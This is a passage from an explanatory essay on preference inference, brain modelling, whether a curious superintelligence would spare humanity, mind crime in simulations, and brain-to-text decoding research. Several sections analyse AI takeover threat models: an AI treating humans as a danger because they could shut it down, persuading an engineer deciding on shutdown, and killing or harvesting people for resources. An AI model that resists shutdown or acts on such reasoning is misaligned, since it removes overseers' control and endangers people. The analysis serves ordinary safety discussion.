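Watching her eat more lunches won't help, because all three versions of her order soup every time. If she starts ordering salad on Fridays, an observer can adjust each explanation to match. Asking her doesn't settle it either, unless the observer assumes she answers truthfully. Saying "I like soup" is also behaviour, and an anti-rational woman who wanted to tell the truth might say it because it was false.

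In their general proof, Armstrong and Mindermann take any behaviour and any reward function, and define a planner that ignores the reward and simply produces the behaviour. Everything a person does is therefore compatible with every possible set of wants. They assume that the observer knows her whole policy and so can predict her perfectly. Their result limits what an AI could know about her wants, but not how well it could predict her.

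*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even perfectly rational people's behaviour reveals their rewards only up to a term that depends on the situations they pass through. For example, a hiker who gained a point on entering each valley and lost it on leaving would take the same route between two hilltop villages as she would without the points. Observing people in more varied environments can partly make up for this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that enough variety lets an observer apply what it has learned in new settings, even if it never identifies the exact reward. But variety can't distinguish a rational person who maximises a reward *R* from an anti-rational one who minimises −*R*, because both make the same choice in every environment.

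Armstrong and Mindermann find that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, doesn't rule out the anti-rational explanation, even though it seems roundabout. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, and a program describing the rational woman needs only a short extra instruction, to reverse both signs, to describe the anti-rational one. They argue that the indifferent explanation is probably simpler than the true one, because it leaves out her biases, which take a lot of detail to describe. For example, in an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

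The conjecture that the true explanation is more complex may be wrong, because a person's behaviour is so intricate that the shortest program for producing it might include her wants and biases as working parts. Even then, the problem of the reversed signs would remain.

To break the tie, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which can't come from observation alone. The most common is that people choose an option more often the more they like it. In the standard formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β*R*), where *R* is how much a person values the option and β measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. If she orders soup three times as often as salad, soup is worth ln(3)/β, or about 1.1/β, more to her. Reversing the signs of both β and *R* would give exactly the same odds, so the formula rules out the anti-rational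 version only because its users require β to be positive.

It is reasonable to assume that β is positive, because each of us knows from experience that wanting soup tends to make us order it, and other people are built much as we are. A machine couldn't appeal to that experience, though it could pick up the assumption from human writing. Natural selection doesn't justify the assumption, since an anti-rational creature that wanted to starve would eat just as well as a rational one that wanted to live. The formula is less reasonable for people who systematically act against their own wishes. Under it, every cigarette a woman smoked would count as evidence that she wanted to smoke, even if she had tried to quit six times.

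Another approach assumes that people learn to choose well over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before finding that she likes thrillers best. If the observer knows only that her average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero, it can do nearly as well as she does by copying her last choice. But no method can guarantee that it will learn how much she likes everything else. She may end up watching only thrillers and never reveal whether comedies were a close second. If she keeps choosing according to the exp(βR) formula while her estimates of her own tastes improve, an observer that knows β can also recover the strength of her preferences.

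Looking inside her head would provide more evidence but would still require assumptions. *Learning human preferences*, a later post on the same problem, considers someone who has a person's complete algorithm, with none of the parts labelled, and still has to decide which parts are preferences and which are beliefs. The post suggests some helpful assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. A commenter replied that an AI might find the idea of a preference useful anyway. For example, someone who separates a hockey team's aims from its other habits can easily predict what will happen when the teams swap ends.

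That is a good reason to expect an AI to develop some concept of preference. It might still disagree with people about what counts as a preference and what as a mistake, since people themselves disagree about this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

The ambiguity is a problem if an AI's goal is to bring the woman a lunch she will enjoy, but not if its goal is only to sell her soup, because she will buy some in all three cases.

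### Understanding or modelling the brain

Someone might have complete access to a brain and still not understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and other early home computers. They could check their answers because engineers already understood the chip completely. An earlier project had photographed it, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation that could run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

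Jonas and Kording first disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage, and checked whether each game would still start. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while losing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors were parts of simple circuits, such as those for addition, but an investigator might have concluded that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

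Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined were not directly involved in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. One analysis did pick out the chip's clock signal, but none of the methods produced the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

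Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from microprocessors. Brains are slower, do far more in parallel, and evolved instead of being designed by a small team. They also studied the chip only as it started three games. But they argue that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to study, since it has only one type of transistor and they could manipulate any part of it.

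Better theory might succeed where these methods failed. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, recalls an earlier joke that a biologist would study a radio by getting a hundred of them, removing a transistor from each and seeing what happened. An engineer would trace the circuit. A superintelligence might be able to do something similar for a brain, and nothing in the microprocessor study suggests that it couldn't. The study also shows that prediction can require very little understanding, since anyone with the simulation could forecast every voltage on the chip without knowing what any circuit was for.

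Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that nobody could emulate a person in software. They reason that this would require a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour of the human brain and nervous system, and that no such model is possible for a complex system. They call a system complex if it is chaotic and its parts and boundaries change over time, among other features. They also say that emulating human intelligence is the only way to build a machine that matches it. They conclude that such a machine is as impossible as perpetual motion, and that no machine will ever reach even the general intelligence of a crow.

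One of their chapters is titled "Why machines will not master human language". Language models have since become fluent in conversation, though nobody built them by emulating a brain. This is strong evidence against the claim that emulation is the only route to human abilities, but it doesn't refute their separate claim that nobody can model the brain well enough to emulate it.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they show only that emulation is impossible in practice with current mathematics. They reply in the book that a solution would take a bigger discovery than calculus, but a superintelligence might make one. Simon doubts that exact models are necessary. Nobody can exactly solve the equations for three bodies attracting each other, except in special cases, yet NASA's approximations have been good enough to fly spacecraft to asteroids.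 He also distinguishes copying a particular mind from building a new one of the same general kind. Forecasters may not know exactly where a hurricane will land, but they can still build a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. An AI could similarly learn how people tend to behave without reproducing any one of them.

### Good enough prediction

Chaos probably rules out an exact forecast of one person's life years in advance, since that would include events as unpredictable as a chance meeting on a train. Forecasts about large groups can be much better. If 10,000 drivers each have a 5 percent chance of crashing in a year, an insurer has little idea which of them will crash. But if the crashes are independent, it can expect about 500, and in 95 percent of years the number will be between roughly 457 and 543. Group forecasts fail when something affects everyone at once, such as an ice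 storm, or when one unusual person changes what everybody else does. *AI Needs Us?* raises a valid concern about rare events, although only experiments can show how accurate forecasts of people are in practice.

An AI can also keep measuring. If its uncertainty about someone doubles at every step, one well-chosen yes-or-no question per step will halve it again, so it never builds up. This makes steering people much easier than forecasting them. The bus AI can move one stop, read the complaints, and then either move another or put the first one back, without knowing in January how passengers will feel about a new network in December. A chatbot trying to persuade someone can adjust its argument after every reply. As *Learning human preferences* points out, engineers choose a model to suit its purpose, and a model meant to control a system only has to be good enough to control it.

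Steering by feedback depends on being able to try again after a mistake. An AI that misjudges a passenger can try again the next morning, but one that misjudges an engineer who is deciding whether to shut it down may be turned off before it can correct the mistake.

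## Whether being worth studying would protect people

An AI that could predict people well enough for every practical purpose might still find them interesting. Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that this interest would keep humanity alive. He explained his reasoning in a live audio discussion on Twitter, just after founding xAI to build an AI that would try to understand the universe. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes him as saying that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the Solar System combined.

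### Musk's argument and the chimpanzees

Musk gave a fuller version in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI has to be curious to understand the universe, and that it would be curious about where humanity is going, among other things. It could never find that out if it wiped us out. Patel asked why it wouldn't find robots more interesting. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would free up resources for only "a very small number" of extra robots, all much like the ones the AI already had, and that the AI would lose the information associated with humanity.

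Sparing people would take very little from an AI that had the whole Solar System to use, since Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If the AI liked variety, as Musk seems to expect, the benefit wouldn't have to be large either, and people wouldn't have to be the most interesting thing in the universe. Suppose the AI found a million kinds of thing equally interesting, and got less out of each extra unit of energy it used on any one of them. It would do best to divide its energy equally among them, and humanity's millionth of the Sun's output would be about 2,000 times the sunlight that now reaches Earth.

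But an AI would have to decide what to do about people while it was still confined to Earth. The land, factories and power stations that people use would then be a large share of the resources it could get. People might also be dangerous to it, since they could switch it off or build a rival. The AI would have to spread into space and make itself secure before it could spare people with little loss or risk, and people would have to survive until then.

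Musk often compares people living alongside a superintelligence to chimpanzees living alongside people. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, an interview from before he founded xAI, he warned that humans had pushed other primates into small habitats, cages and zoos, and that this was "one possible outcome for us". By 2026 he found the comparison more reassuring. When Patel pointed out that humans trying to understand the universe haven't helped chimpanzees to spread, Musk answered that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but have made protected zones for them instead.

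Elon Musk said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that people were as unlikely to stay in charge of AI as chimpanzees were to be in charge of people. He still expected a curious, truth-seeking AI to "foster humanity". That October, in a broadcast interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, he suggested that a superintelligence might have little interest in controlling us, much as people don't usually interfere with chimpanzees in the forest, according to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026).

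Chimpanzees are not a very encouraging example. They are endangered in the wild, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests. The reserves exist because some people care about chimpanzees. Curiosity has not reliably protected them, since scientists kept them in laboratories for decades and infected them with hepatitis. The comparison in the October interview also relies on the AI having little interest in us, whereas Musk's original argument relied on it being very interested.

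### What curious researchers do to their subjects

Three days after the Twitter discussion, Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that scientific curiosity about fruit flies "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke at them to see what happens.

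This assumes that nothing else the AI cares about would restrain its curiosity, and that it would learn more by interfering than by watching. The best reply is that some research requires leaving the subjects alone. A biologist who wants to know how wolves hunt won't learn much from wolves in a pen, and Musk's AI is supposed to want to see what humanity becomes. But an AI that didn't want to disturb us would have as much reason to let a famine continue as to leave a city alone. Watching is also a poor way to find out what causes what. If the AI wondered whether religion makes people generous, it would have trouble telling just by watching, because religious people differ from others in so many ways, and it might well want to run an experiment.

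The AI's interest might also run out. Alexander recalls that scientists have occasionally made colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as testing how long rats struggle before they drown. Similarly, Musk told Patel that we might be living in a simulation, and he thought whoever was running it would switch it off if it became boring.

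One reply, the argument from irreducibility, is that people are too complex for an AI ever to finish studying them. A more modest reply is that the AI couldn't be sure it had finished. Extinction is irreversible, and a question might come up later that only living people could answer. Suppose keeping people alive takes 1 unit of the AI's resources, and the AI thinks there is a 1 percent chance of such a question. It should keep them alive if the answer would be worth more than 100 units.

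This is a good reason for an AI to spare some humans, but it doesn't protect most of us. Studying a few thousand people in a sealed valley might answer the question just as well, and they would take far fewer resources to keep. Musk's point about robots also weakens his argument. If one more robot adds almost nothing because it is so much like the others, the AI might think the same about one more person.

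Alexander also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. An AI could dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and then run simulations. Some of the simulated people could be as crude as the citizens in the computer game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone and vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient. After simulating a trillion other kinds of intelligent life, it would lose interest in the subject and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

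This objection assumes that a scan could capture enough about a person, which is beyond present technology. Even if it could, whether simulations could replace people would depend on what the AI wanted to know. Simulations would be better than the originals for learning what creatures like us tend to do, because the AI could run the twentieth century a thousand times with small changes. But if it wanted to know what the actual human race would do next, it would have to observe real people, because noise and chaos would make any simulation diverge from what they did. Musk's argument therefore works only if the AI is curious about the actual human race.

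Nobody knows how to give an AI such a specific interest, and Alexander thinks this is a serious problem in itself. Developers train an AI by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, but many goals can lead to the same behaviour during training. He imagines an AI that developers reward whenever it seems curious. It discovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune, so the training appears to have worked. But it might really want to know the nature and position of every atom in the Solar System. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the Solar System, because it could be certain that it knew everything about an empty one. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because new people would make the world more complicated.

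Alexander agrees that this problem isn't unique to curiosity, since developers can't reliably give an AI any other goal. Musk told Patel that xAI was working on tools to look inside an AI's mind and trace where its thinking had gone wrong. He also said he was dealing in probabilities and trying was better than not trying.

Another possible reply is that language models already learn what people mean by curiosity from human writing, so nobody would have to define it from scratch. Alexander similarly suggests that an AI might one day learn morality from human literature. But people with ordinary human curiosity ran the experiments on rats, and if developers could reliably teach an AI a human concept, they could also teach it kindness. Musk himself doesn't rely entirely on curiosity. He told Patel that he would remind Grok, xAI's chatbot, to "expand human consciousness". If that worked, people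 would be safe because the AI had a goal directly about them.

In 2023, Musk preferred curiosity to morality because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and because teaching an AI to be good might make it easy for the AI to flip to the opposite. People call this flip the Waluigi effect, after the villainous opposite of Luigi in the Super Mario games. Alexander saw little evidence for it at the time. He also pointed out that a curious AI could flip too, and might then sterilise the Earth because it preferred boring moon dust to interesting cities.

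As for whose morality to use, Alexander thinks Musk would still be choosing a goal for everyone, and one he couldn't take back. The owner of an obedient AI could order it to be curious, then order it to stop if it began vivisecting people, but an AI made curious first might not obey. This comparison assumes developers could make a superintelligence obedient, which Alexander admits they don't yet know how to do. It also leaves open what the owner would order it to do.

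### Better uses for the same atoms

Musk compares humanity with rocks, but an AI would have many more options than that. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would compare humanity with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy. If I(x) is how interesting the AI finds *x*, Musk's claim is:

I(humanity) > I(rocks)

To be safe from an AI that wanted only the most interesting use of its resources, people would need something much stronger:

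I(humanity) ≥ I(x), for every *x* it could make from the same resources

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It*, discusses an AI that loves symmetry. Such an AI could make far more symmetrical things by rearranging the atoms in people and their factories than by keeping people for their nearly symmetrical bodies and the many car wheels they make. Even if it had a peculiar notion of symmetry that ranked humans very highly, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the clones using as few resources as possible. The example uses symmetry instead of truth because symmetry sounds less noble, which makes it easier to see the mistake in arguing that the AI would treasure people.

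Chickens are in a similar position. Hens are still the most efficient way farmers have to make eggs, but this hasn't been good for hens. Farmers bred them to lay faster and put them in factory farms, while some chickens bred for meat grow breasts so large that they can't walk. Animals may also stop being useful in this way. Cows are an expensive way to make beef, and several startups are trying to make it without them.

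The argument assumes that the AI could make almost anything and would pursue its goal as efficiently as possible. An AI that liked variety wouldn't need to put humanity first, as in the example with a million kinds of thing. But a superintelligence might think of many more than a million. If it found more than about two billion kinds equally interesting, humanity's share of the Sun's output would be less than Earth gets now. The sentient lizard-people that Alexander imagines might be one of those kinds. The AI might also spend humanity's share on whatever it found interesting about us. Alexander's example is an AI that is fascinated by fingerprints and grows a trillion human fingers in vats.

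The best reply is that an AI might value the original people, as a museum values an original Rembrandt. The museum wouldn't exchange it for a more beautiful painting, or even for a perfect copy, because it wants the one Rembrandt painted. An AI that felt this way about the people who built it wouldn't accept anything else it could make from their atoms as a substitute. Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that an AI would want to preserve its history and also want to keep people alive for that purpose. Even if it did, it might preserve them as a museum preserves a painting, by controlling their surroundings and not letting them leave.

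They conclude that an AI would have to care about us at least a little to keep us alive and well. Some people pressure factory farms to treat chickens better because they care about chickens, and wanting cheap eggs would never be enough to make them do it.

### Records, relics and copies

An AI that wanted to preserve something of humanity might not need living people. In an If Anyone Builds It answer on whether AI would find us historically important, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could preserve our brains in amber or record the arrangement of our atoms in a digital file. This might be enough for an AI that valued its history, just as parish records are often enough for a historian studying a village. They mostly expect a superintelligence to simply kill us, but they can't rule out that it would keep records or occasionally run emulations of people in a controlled setting.

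The most plausible story they know of in which humanity keeps living after superintelligence involves aliens. The AI keeps records of people who once lived and sends probes to harvest the energy of other stars. The probes eventually reach aliens who have a superintelligence to defend them. Some of the aliens buy a copy of the records and use it to run digital people for their own purposes. These people would live in a kind of alien zoo, and they could debate whether everyone had technically died.

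The AI in this story only has to think that somebody else might be curious about people, even if it isn't curious itself. It would still have the record after selling a copy, so waiting for a buyer would require little more than storage.

Whether any of this would count as survival depends partly on whether a running copy of a woman would be her or a new person with her memories, and philosophers disagree about that. A file that nobody runs presumably has no experiences, so it would make no difference to her whether it sat in storage for a year or a million years. If someone did run it, the copy would have no control over what happened to it or when it stopped running. Its life might be much better than extinction if its owner were kind, but much worse if someone used it in experiments.

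### Mind crime

Simulated people could suffer even if the AI left everyone on Earth alone. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term *mind crime* for wrongs done to conscious beings inside a computation. According to Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 12*, his example is an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. The experiments could be cruel, and Thomas (2017), in *On mindcrime*, notes that electronics would let the AI do harm far faster than anyone could in the physical world.

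This assumes that a computation can be conscious. Bostrom and Carl Shulman make the same assumption about suitably designed AI in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, though they add that on some views a being's interests can matter morally even if it isn't conscious. Someone who thinks only living tissue can feel anything might see no more wrong in these simulations than in a cruel scene in a novel.

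An AI might also create people without meaning to. Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) explains how this could happen by comparing it to astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the movements of the planets with cycles and epicycles, which didn't much resemble the real Solar System. Later models were far more accurate because they resembled it more closely, calculating moment by moment where each planet was and how gravity would move it.

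The same might happen with an AI trying to predict people. Its model of a woman would have to predict what she would say if someone asked whether she was conscious. A detailed enough model would answer that it was conscious, and Yudkowsky thinks it would do so for much the same reason that she does. There would be a moral problem if the model was anyone at all, even if it was a different person from her with different experiences.

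The weakest step in this argument is from a model's accuracy to its resemblance to a brain. A good imitation of someone needn't work as her brain does, as with the language model trained on a diary. In a later article, Yudkowsky and his co-authors accept that an AI able to model people in detail might usually be too advanced to need to simulate them one by one. It could instead calculate with probabilities covering many possible people at once. But they warn that this might not prevent mind crime. The AI might treat some parts of a mind abstractly but compute the rest in enough detail for the result to be conscious, and nobody knows how much detail that would take.

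There could be far more victims than people who have ever lived, because an AI might try out many models of each person and discard the ones that made bad predictions. If it tested a million models of each of eight billion people, and every model was a person, it would create and destroy eight quadrillion people. It might do this during an ordinary task, since even reading the instructions for a toaster oven involves working out what the writer meant.

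An AI could also commit mind crime without studying people. It might simulate whole alien civilisations to learn what aliens were like. Some of its own components might be conscious, and so might the future versions of itself that it considered building and then rejected.

### The search for a nonperson predicate

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a *nonperson predicate*, a test that certifies some computations as definitely not being people. The AI would apply it to a program before running it. If N is the test:

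N(program) = 0 means that the program is definitely not a person
N(program) = 1 means that it might be

The AI could run only programs that scored 0. The test could wrongly reject any number of harmless programs, but it must never approve a program that is a person. This makes it easier to build than a test that sorts every program correctly. Several partial tests could also be used together, because a 0 from any one would be enough to approve a program.

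The bus AI, for instance, might predict passenger numbers with a short formula based on the weather and the day of the week. Even a crude test could safely allow that formula, and it would rule out a detailed simulation of each passenger's thoughts.

A test that rejected every program would be perfectly safe but useless. A useful test would have to pass programs complicated enough to model people well, and Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that he had no such test. Building one would require knowing a property that every person must have, so that any program without it could not be a person. This would take less than a full theory of consciousness, but researchers still disagree about what consciousness requires.

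Approving whole categories of apparently harmless program, such as simulations of objects moving under gravity, could still let through a simulated person, because a big enough system of moving objects could work as a computer that runs one. Yudkowsky and his co-authors argue that the same problem arises with any category flexible enough to express every possible computation. An AI trying hard to predict people might even find such a case. If the test blocked its best model of a person, the next best model might also be a person, in a form the test didn't detect.

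A commenter on the 2008 post asked why people couldn't leave this problem to a friendly AI. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious. If someone asked it what humanity would decide about personhood after a thousand years of thought, it might try to answer by simulating people thinking. People would therefore need the test before they could safely ask the AI to design one.

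Another commenter doubted that personhood was all-or-nothing, since most people care less about a dog than about a human, and less still about a fly. If personhood comes in degrees, even a complete theory of consciousness wouldn't show where to draw the line. Somebody would have to decide how much like a person a program could be before the AI was forbidden to run it.

Yudkowsky and his co-authors suggest ways to make progress without a complete answer. An AI might help people understand consciousness while committing as little mind crime as possible, by making sure that the people it modelled were happy and by storing them instead of deleting them. That would still mean creating people for the sake of research. Developers could instead build a limited AI whose only models of minds were a few simple ones that were almost certainly not conscious. Such an AI might still do valuable work in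 other fields, but it couldn't study people in any depth.

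## Experiments that read speech and images from brain recordings

Researchers can measure how well existing machines read minds. *Decoding* means inferring what a person perceives, says or imagines from recordings of their brain activity. The results depend heavily on the instrument. Functional MRI (fMRI) can locate activity to within a few millimetres, but it is slow because it tracks blood oxygen, which takes several seconds to respond when neurons become active. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. It is fast, but signals from neighbouring areas blur together. Surgically implanted electrodes give much clearer signals, but only from a few tiny patches of the brain.

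### How a decoder works

Researchers usually build a decoder in three steps. First, they record someone's brain during a task whose content they know, such as watching a particular video. Then they train a model to predict *features* of that content from the recording, which are numbers that describe properties such as a text's topic or where a picture's edges are. Finally, they record the person during a new task, predict the features, and use a language or image model to produce a text or picture that fits them.

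Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, applied this method to short silent videos. Six volunteers each spent about 17 hours on the experiments in an fMRI scanner and watched 2,180 videos. Online workers had written 20 captions for each video, and a language model converted the captions into features representing their meaning. Horikawa then estimated each feature as a weighted sum of activity across the brain:

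feature = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each *x* is the activity in one small cube of brain, and the weights *w* come from the training videos.

To describe a new video, the system started from a meaningless placeholder. A second language model suggested words to insert or replace, and the system kept the versions whose features best matched those predicted from brain activity. It repeated this 100 times. Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity* describes a volunteer who watched someone jump from the top of a waterfall. The system's guesses began with "spring flow" and ended with "a person jumps over a deep water fall on a mountain ridge".

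The descriptions were good enough to pick out the right video from 100 about half the time, compared with 1 percent by chance. When the volunteers closed their eyes and recalled videos they had seen, the system identified the right video nearly 40 percent of the time for the best of them.

The recall test was run under favourable conditions, because the volunteers had practised and Horikawa averaged five recordings for each video, although a single recording sometimes produced a comprehensible description. Each trial began with a written description of the video to recall, which might have affected the recording. But for most volunteers, brain activity recorded while they were reading gave results closer to chance, so picturing the scene seems to have mattered more than reading about it.

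Accuracy fell only slightly when Horikawa left out the brain's language areas. The descriptions were also in English, although the volunteers were native Japanese speakers and one knew little English. A machine might therefore be able to describe a scene that someone is picturing but hasn't put into words.

### What comes from the brain

A decoder combines evidence from the recording with a language or image model's knowledge of what texts or pictures are usually like. Bayes' rule shows how this works for words:

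P(words | recording) ∝ P(recording | words) × P(words)

The first factor on the right measures how well the recording fits the words. The second is the probability of the words before considering the recording, which a language model can estimate.

Suppose a hospital patient wants milk, and the recording fits "milk" better than "water" by 7 to 6. If the language model gives "water" ten times the probability of "milk", the combined odds favour "water" by 60 to 7, and the decoder outputs the wrong word. Prior knowledge corrects many errors, but it also makes unusual messages harder to decode.

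Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, measured how much each source contributed. They used MEG recordings of a person listening to audiobooks, podcasts and spoken sentences, and assembled the recordings of single words into 100 short requests that a patient might make. They scored the output by its *word error rate*:

word error rate = (substitutions + omissions + insertions) / words in the correct text

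| What the program used | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| Brain recordings alone | 74.3% |
| Both together | 36.6% |
| Language model, with brain evidence assigned to the wrong words | 88.3% |
| Language model, with random noise in place of the recordings | 97.1% |

Neither source helped much alone, but using both halved the errors. The test was easier than ordinary conversation. The program chose from only 92 words and was given the number of words to decode, the time each one began, and five recordings of each. With one recording per word, the error rate was 65.6 percent. Jayalath and Parker Jones had also stated in the language model's prompt that a patient was speaking to hospital staff. With a more general prompt and five recordings, the error rate was 55.2 percent.

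Horikawa checked whether the sentence structure in mind captioning came from the language model. Scrambling the words of a description usually made it fit the brain-derived features less well, which suggests that the recordings contained some information about who was doing what to whom. But most of the videos showed ordinary scenes, so Horikawa couldn't tell whether the system would correctly describe an unusual event, such as a man biting a dog. He calls its output an interpretation of mental content, not a literal reconstruction.

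### Sentences that people type

Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2 uses brain recordings to decode sentences as people type them. For *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each in a MEG scanner while they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. The average word error rate was 39 percent. The best participant's was 22 percent, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

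The volunteers heard a sentence, paused, and typed it without seeing the text on a screen. In *Text Without Typing*, one neural network turned the recording into characters, another grouped them into words and estimated their meanings, and a language model used both to write the sentence. Unlike the previous version, described in *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), this system doesn't need the timing of each key press.

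The language model cut the word error rate from 55 to 39 percent but raised the share of wrong characters from 28 to 31 percent. When the brain signal was weak, the model tended to produce a fluent sentence that was completely wrong. For the participant with the worst results, "cars are not allowed on this road" came out as "had she not fallen down the stairs", with six of the seven words wrong. Someone who saw only the output would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

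The useful signals came mainly from the motor cortex, which controls finger movements. In this respect, using the system is more like watching someone's hands than reading her thoughts. If a woman typed "I'm fine" while thinking she wasn't, the system would presumably output "I'm fine".

The system improved steadily with more data. The first network got about 50 percent of characters wrong with 20 hours of recordings and about 25 percent wrong with all 90 hours, a drop of roughly 12 percentage points for each doubling of the data. The improvement must eventually slow, since errors can't fall below zero, but it showed no sign of levelling off by 90 hours. The system is still much less accurate than implants, which can decode typing with word error rates below 2 percent.

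Three AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also helped to improve the decoder by finding code changes that reduced errors for all the participants. They did much worse on a more open-ended task, where their extensive changes crashed most of the computing jobs.

### Accuracy without brain data

A decoder can seem to read the brain while relying on other information. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) tested a method on 723 people who read or listened to a total of five million words. For each word, a neural network received three seconds of recording, starting when the word began. The network was about 50 percent more accurate, on average, when it processed all the words in a sentence together rather than separately.

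In September 2026, Jayalath and Parker Jones showed that this improvement could come from the timing of the words. Most words last much less than three seconds, so the recording for one word overlaps with the recording for the next. If the second word begins *d* seconds after the first, then in the part they share:

first recording at time t + d = second recording at time t

The network can find the gap *d* by lining up the parts where the two recordings overlap. The gap indicates roughly how long the first word lasted, which helps to identify the word, because "the" is usually much shorter than "hospital".

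To test this, Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the brain recordings with artificial signals that were unrelated to the words but kept the same overlaps. The network picked the right word from 50 common ones 22.0 percent of the time with the artificial signals and 22.3 percent with real recordings. A version that received only the gaps between words scored 22.9 percent. When the network had real recordings but had to identify each word separately, it scored 9.5 percent.

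The real recordings did contain information about the words, since decoding them was more accurate than guessing, which would be right only 2 percent of the time. But timing alone could explain almost all of the improvement from processing the words together. This fits the original results, in which processing words together helped in seven of the nine datasets. The other two were the only ones in which every word had the same amount of time.

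The shortcut would not work for reading silent thoughts, because nobody could tell the program when each word began. Removing it also made the decoder better at producing sentences. The 36.6 percent error rate in the table comes from a version that processes each word separately. The original method, with the same language model and five recordings per word, got 79.4 percent of words wrong, which was worse than using the language model alone.

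The earlier version of Brain2Qwerty passed a similar check. It identified 6.8 percent of characters from artificial signals, close to chance, compared with 34.9 percent from real recordings. The new version can't use the shortcut because it doesn't receive the timing of the keystrokes.

*Technical Report on RUNE* (Yang and Duan, 2026) describes a program that ranks 50 candidate words and puts the right one in its top ten 64 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The program still processes overlapping recordings together, so timing might account for some of its accuracy. Yang and Duan also found two defects in the code for an earlier system, and fixing them raised that system's score from 53 to 60 percent.

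A score of 64 percent on this task doesn't mean that a program can transcribe 64 percent of what someone hears. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* that choosing from a list, recovering the general meaning and transcribing the exact words require different tests. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) reports that, for whole sentences of heard speech decoded from brain recordings made without surgery, the best earlier word error rate was 88 percent. The much lower figure of 36.6 percent comes from short requests with a small vocabulary.

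These corrections mean that some published progress came from sources other than the brain. They also show that better software can extract more information from the same recordings, so today's error rates are a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do with those recordings.

### Silent speech from implants

Implanted electrodes can pick up words that people say only in their heads. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) worked with four people who had lost clear speech through a stroke or the nerve disease ALS and already had electrodes in the motor cortex as part of a trial to restore communication. Imagining a word produced a pattern of activity similar to trying to say it, but weaker.

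Three of the participants silently said sentences the researchers gave them while a computer decoded the words in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates were 14, 24 and 33 percent. Two participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates of 26 and 54 percent. The system had trained on up to an hour of each person's inner speech, along with earlier recordings of them trying to speak aloud.

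Kunz and colleagues then looked for inner speech they hadn't asked for. Two participants counted shapes of a particular colour in a grid, with no instructions about how to count. The decoder could output only numbers, and the numbers tended to rise during each trial. Its language model treated each number independently, so it couldn't have produced the rise by predicting the next number in a count.

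One participant also memorised sequences of three arrows before moving a joystick in the same directions. The researchers could partly decode the sequence, probably because she was silently repeating words such as "up, right, up". They couldn't do this when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she memorised the same kind of movements in the form of a drawing.

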